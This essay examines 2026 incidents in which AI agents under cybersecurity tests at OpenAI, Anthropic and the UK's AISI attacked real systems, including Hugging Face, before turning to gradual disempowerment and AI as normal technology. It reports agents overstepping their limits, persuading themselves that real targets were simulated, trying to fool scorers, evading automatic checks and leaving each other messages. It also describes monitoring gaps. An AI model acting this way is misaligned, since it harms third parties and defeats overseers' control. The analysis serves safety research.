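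The three models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It also tried to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account, a small example of how even a limited task can make resources useful. A newer research model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might behave better, but warned against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

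### An assigned task, a learned aim or a faulty test?

AISI and Anthropic mostly explain the incidents as cases of an AI system pursuing its assigned task beyond the permitted limits. AISI wrote that its agent acted to solve its assigned challenge, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such incidents "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

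This explanation is convincing for most of Anthropic's runs, because the company had told its models to break into a system and had wrongly assured them that everything was simulated. It is less convincing for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told the agents to use a particular weakness and warned them that any other method would fail. An agent that tried to fool the scorer was trying to get the mark without doing the task, rather than doing the task by forbidden means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

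Learned aims explain more of this behaviour. If training had taught the models to pursue high scores and help other agents, they would try to deceive a scorer and sometimes sacrifice their own results for the group. OpenAI found that it had rewarded both cheating and unapproved cooperation, which supports this explanation.

But these aims seem to depend heavily on the situation. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. METR found that agents often tried to evade automatic checks but rarely wrote about hiding from people. Neither inquiry found a plan that extended beyond the tests. The evidence supports learned tendencies to seek a score and to cooperate, but not the stable, long-term goals that Omohundro and Bostrom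 had in mind.

Faulty test design explains why these tendencies appeared when they did. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which (22 per cent) no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also had warnings. Its staff investigated suspicious activity from an ExploitGym run on 27 June and decided that they did not need to stop it. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, but the managers responsible for security incidents had not understood how important this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

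A flaw in a test, such as an impossible task, cannot by itself explain why models that take the same test behave differently. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. Chance may explain part of this gap, and so may imitation, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

### How to tell the explanations apart

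Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing one condition at a time, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. If agents stop breaking the rules once every task is solvable, faulty tests were the main cause. To find out whether an agent pursues the task or the score, researchers could give it a task that it can complete honestly but that a faulty grader will mark as a failure. An agent that pursues the task should leave its correct answer in place, while one that pursues the score should change the answer or tamper with the grader.

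If a model has a goal of its own, that goal should also appear in unrelated tasks, including ones where pursuing it brings no reward. The closest evidence so far comes from the agents that ruined their own results to help others. OpenAI could test its explanation by training a similar model without rewarding cheating or cooperation and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

Outsiders have not been able to do most of this. METR could not run the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident, and the agreed scope of the inquiry excluded how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to record such incidents and investigate what "motives" lay behind the most serious ones and how training produced them. The agents' written reasoning is useful for this, but it may omit or misstate what caused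 an action.

### Could people still stop them?

In each case, people could stop the tests once they knew what was happening:

| | Behaviour began | Staff noticed | Staff stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 July | 19–20 July | Tests soon after the alert of 19 July; all use of the main model by 25 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Within an hour of the alert |
| Anthropic | April | 23–24 July | All cybersecurity tests on 23 July |

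The weakness was in detecting what the agents were doing, the first step in a control loop. Anthropic's models had broken into real systems about three months before anyone at the company knew, and the two affected organisations it had made contact with by the end of July had not noticed either. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only after Hugging Face announced the attack, and a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

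OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of what agents write and do. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff who receive a serious alert now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm; otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

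## How far does the comparison between infrastructures and AI hold?

Writers have compared AI with corporations, governments, cities and electricity, and drawn opposite conclusions. Some say that people have lived with artificial minds for centuries and should expect trouble from the new ones. Others say that an AI model is no more a mind than a stock market is.

### Markets and bureaucracies

In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations old, slow AIs. A company can outlive everyone who works for it, and it has to keep making money whatever its staff want. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, by the economist Brad DeLong, extends the idea to markets, bureaucracies, democracies, professions and ideologies. Prices, for example, combine what millions of buyers and sellers know, though none of them is trying to share it. DeLong thinks that modern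 life would collapse without such systems and that they can terrify the people caught up in them. He sees the new AI systems as fast, adaptive and "potentially" autonomous. He gives no evidence that they could be autonomous, and the history of markets can't provide any.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi use the same comparison to argue that AI models are not minds. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. People have long talked as if markets and bureaucracies had intentions, and Farrell and Shalizi think people now make the same mistake about AI.

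In their account, all these systems work by replacing a complicated situation with a simpler summary, which they call a *coarse-graining*. Grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good wheat into poor wheat to sell it at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. A language model summarises the text it learned from and handles common cases better than rare ones. An agency that used AI to summarise letters from the public would learn about the usual complaints but might miss a single letter describing a new problem.

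Farrell and Shalizi show convincingly that an impersonal system can harm people without wanting anything, but they are less convincing on whether AI models have goals. A civil servant also learns from language, records and other people's habits, and can still want a promotion, so a model could be a product of human culture and have goals too. Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes people interpreting the break-in at Hugging Face either as the start of a machine civilisation or as an ordinary security failure. Only evidence about how the agents behaved can settle that dispute.

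Corporations and AI also differ in who does the work. Every step in a company's plan used to need a person, who could refuse an order, leak a document, strike or resign.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines what would happen if institutions no longer needed people. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on human participation. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to obey.

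If AI could do this work better and more cheaply, that dependence would disappear. Competition would push institutions to switch to AI even if nobody wanted the overall result. A firm that kept its human staff would lose customers to one that did not, and a government that held back would worry about its rivals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes this pressure in *Import AI 458* (2026), writing that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done elegantly, but that there was no coordinated global slowdown.

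People often use one institution to correct another, as when voters make a government regulate an industry. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the economy, culture and the state would instead reinforce one another in weakening human influence. Companies that profited from AI could pay for lobbying and advertising. People who got their news and companionship from AI might stop objecting to AI officials, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to restrain them. Eventually people might be unable to recover their influence.

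*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that teams of people and AI assistants will probably outcompete people working alone before AI does so by itself. If the assistants distort their users' judgement, the teams' work will reflect human values less well. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations where this risk was greater. The ratings are some evidence that people may welcome a harmful influence, but they do not show that people are losing control of any institution.

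The closest historical parallel is the *rentier state*, a country whose government is funded by income from oil or another resource instead of taxes on its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on health care, schools and public jobs for their citizens. These two countries better illustrate what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because their citizens can be comfortable and still have little say in government.

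Oil income does not always make a state more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found large oil reserves in 1969 and still is one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency in that direction, though Michael Ross and others dispute this for the years since the 1970s. But even an oil state needs people as soldiers and clerks. A state that could automate those jobs too would depend on its citizens less than any rentier state has.

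*Token Taxes* proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. (AI companies charge for their models by the "token", a small piece of text.) The money could support people who lost their jobs. But the government would then depend on income from AI, which is the problem described in the comparison with oil.

Farrell and Shalizi give a reason to doubt that AI can replace people in government. Officials often have to choose between goals that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, a US jobs agency in the 1930s, had to weigh projects that would stimulate the economy against immediate help for the unemployed. Calculation can't settle such a choice because the answer depends on what people value.

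Governments might remove the people anyway. One of the two authors asked someone close to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, whether dismissing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it did not matter because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026. People can therefore lose their jobs because an institution's leaders believe AI will soon do the work, whether or not it can.

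### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that speeds up the loss of influence. He points out that people who lose their jobs or their freedom also organise, strike and sometimes riot. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, as critics accused Hughes and Winner.

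Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a longer tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese government keeps tight control of its companies. Within a country, people who depended on the AI industry for their living might defend it against people it had put out of work. He uses the term *social singularity* for an upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI before the technology arrives. Such an upheaval could change which systems companies build, or stop them from building some.

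His historical examples are mixed. The Luddites, English textile workers, began breaking machines in 1811. The government sent about 12,000 troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 had more success. Soldiers and courts crushed the revolt, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

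In 2023, American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička treats this as an early sign of organised resistance, but the strike also fits the argument he is attacking. The studios gave way because they needed scripts, and a strike puts little pressure on employers who don't need the strikers' work.

In a simple model with invented numbers, people start with all the influence they could have over their institutions and lose 5 per cent of what remains each year. If they do nothing about it, they have about 36 per cent left after twenty years. If each year they also win back 4 per cent of all the influence they have lost, their influence levels off at about 44 per cent, where the yearly losses and gains are equal.

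That assumes people's ability to fight back never changes. If it shrinks along with their influence, so that people with half their influence can win back only half as much, a 4 per cent recovery rate is no longer enough, and their influence falls towards zero. At a rate of 10 per cent, it would settle at one half. So adding resistance to the account, as Jedlička recommends, does not by itself prevent the bad outcome. The outcome depends on how strong the resistance is, and on whether people resist with something that AI takes away, such as their labour, or something they keep, such as their votes.

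Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt. They suggest that a government with automated police and soldiers could suppress a revolt without worrying whether its troops would obey. Jedlička mentions this suggestion but thinks they treat conflict as a side issue. Nobody knows whether such a force would work, but the suggestion at least addresses his objection.

Another answer, from *Memetic Capture* (2026), is that people may not notice they have anything to resist. The paper argues that culture forms the preferences people use to judge culture, so a gradual cultural change driven by AI would feel like a change in what they wanted. This applies only to culture, because the paper accepts that people can recognise economic and political losses. The argument is also very hard to test, since a contented public could mean either that nothing is wrong or that the change is complete.

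Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that past societies' success in avoiding technological traps does not guarantee the same luck with AI. His objection works well against the claim that decline would be smooth and inevitable, but it does not show that people would keep their influence.

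### A simulated Manhattan

Alexandros Washburn, the urban designer who blamed a zoning formula for the loss of Pennsylvania Station, worries instead that AI companies rely too much on rules. According to Common Edge, he argues in his book *Chatting With Barbarians* that both people and AI agents will do whatever their surroundings reward.

To test this, Washburn built a simulation called MetaGotham, in which AI agents own and trade property in part of Manhattan. Each agent has a short "constitution" that defines its role. One agent was supposed to build for the long term, but it kept trading land because trading paid well and building was expensive. Washburn concluded that the agent's environment had overridden its constitution.

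The result is plausible, but Common Edge does not say how many times Washburn ran the simulation, which model he used, or how the other agents behaved. Washburn also set the prices, so he had decided in advance that building would be a bad deal. He complains elsewhere that AI agents have unreliable memories, and an agent that forgot its constitution would also abandon it, regardless of the prices.

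He could separate these explanations by giving the same agent the same constitution in a second city where building brings greater rewards than trading, and repeating both versions many times. If the agent builds in the second city and trades in the first, the rewards are probably responsible. He could then make the constitution stricter to see whether that changes the result.

Common Edge compares a trained agent to something rolling downhill towards the lowest error, which confuses training with use. Farrell and Shalizi explain that an optimising program adjusts a language model during training, but the finished model is not an optimiser. Rewards in training can leave a model with lasting habits, as OpenAI found after the July incident, but a model already in use does not automatically pursue whatever is rewarded most around it. Common Edge also says that agents do not learn from each other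 as citizens do, although the same article opens with agents coordinating on a message board.

New York's history shows that a rule can defeat a strong incentive. After the city passed its landmarks law, Penn Central, the successor to the railroad that demolished Pennsylvania Station, wanted to put an office tower of more than fifty storeys above Grand Central Terminal, which would have brought in at least $3 million a year in rent. The city refused, and in 1978 the Supreme Court upheld its decision. The law worked because officials could reject a building before construction began. An instruction to an AI agent has similar force only if something outside the agent can block the forbidden action.

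Washburn instead proposes "nourishing constraints", which slow people down without removing their choices, like a river they have to cross to reach an island. He also suggests questions to ask about an AI system, such as whether an agent's success benefits its neighbours and leaves them more options. The questions are sensible, but Washburn admits he has no blueprint for building a system that would meet these criteria.

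### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They accept that its effects could be as large as electricity's, but expect them to take decades.

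Their reason is that a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes society. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, use software as an example. Researchers invent language models, companies turn them into code editors, and some individuals start using these to make simple apps. People and organisations reorganise what they do only later. Paul David, who wrote the history of the QWERTY keyboard, found a similar delay with electricity. American factories did not get the full benefit of electric motors until about forty years after Edison opened his first power station, because they had to redesign their buildings and working methods.

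Narayanan and Kapoor cited survey results from August 2024, when about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures predate the spread of AI agents. Anthropic's heavy use of Claude to write its own code shows that a company can adopt AI quickly, but Anthropic makes the tool and employs programmers, so its experience is a poor guide to how quickly hospitals or courts will adopt AI.

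In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) has since made an important exception explicit, saying that the framework is correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity". In his summary on AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he writes with Kapoor, he gave recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as one way this could happen. He added that he was not losing sleep over it. Clark has argued that if AI advances as much as he expects, people cannot treat it as a normal technology.

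The exception is reasonable, but it shifts the main disagreement to how much of AI research can be automated. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list an August 2026 essay concluding that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The essay draws on two case studies in which agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. The laboratories report much faster progress from their own measurements. Two case studies are too few to settle the matter, but the people who judged the work had not built the AI.

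Their policy advice has changed less. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they argue against measures such as restricting which models companies can release, and want governments to make society more resilient instead. A bank, for example, can improve its defences against hacking without knowing which model a criminal will use. They admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. The advice is good even if AI turns out not to be normal, but resilience gives less protection against a danger that spreads before anyone has prepared for it.

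A technology can be normal in their sense and still escape control. Electricity spread slowly and people always operated it, yet London ended up with a patchwork of suppliers and many countries came to depend on coal. In July 2026, Narayanan and Akash Kapur warned that businesses could similarly become locked in to their AI suppliers. The comparison with electricity is a good reason not to expect sudden change from AI, but it does little to show that people will stay in charge of the result.

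### Where the comparison breaks down

AI systems resemble infrastructures most closely in how people come to depend on them, and least in how they copy, spread and act:

| | Infrastructures | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Where goals reside | In owners, managers, officials and users | In the same people, though training can also give a model tendencies that nobody chose |
| Speed | Decades to build, though faults can spread in seconds | Months between models, and agents can act faster than people can check |
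| Copying | Each dam or road needs its own materials and labour | Copying a model is quick, but running it needs chips and power |
| Physical durability | Decades for power stations, centuries for streets | About five years for chips, but a model's files can last as long as someone keeps them |
| Need for human operators | Constant, for operation and repair | Agents can work for days alone, but people still build and maintain their equipment |
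| Ability to resist change | Only through costs, laws and people who benefit | Through the same means, and some agents in tests have also got around restrictions |

Economists' and historians' findings about lock-in apply fairly well to AI, because they concern people more than machines. A company that has trained its staff to use one AI model has the same kind of switching cost as an employer whose typists were trained on QWERTY. Competitive pressure and the search for new customers also work in much the same way whether a company has borrowed to build a power station or a data centre, and none of these effects requires AI to have goals.

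Evidence about timing applies less well to AI. Electricity's forty-year delay came partly from the need to rebuild factories, while a company can give its whole staff a new AI model in a day. But the staff still need time to reorganise their work, so adoption could be very fast in some jobs and slow in others. Chips don't last as long as dams, so companies have more chances to change course. Published models can outlast the chips, however, which makes changing course harder.

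The claim that people would permanently lose influence to AI also needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment, and that a loss of influence is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring it. Sweden's switch to driving on the right and the phasing out of CFCs show that people can change an entrenched system while they still run its institutions, but neither case shows what they could do after AI had taken over running them.

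Evidence about whether a model has goals of its own can come only from experiments on the models themselves, not from the history of infrastructure. Street plans can persist for a thousand years and markets lack intentions, but neither fact changes how likely it is that an AI agent wants to avoid being switched off.

Every infrastructure described here would stop if people refused to run it. Gradual disempowerment is the prospect of losing that limit, which would be the most important difference between AI and these infrastructures. So far, AI still needs people. Technicians repair the data centres, engineers run the chip factories and power stations, and OpenAI's staff shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face.
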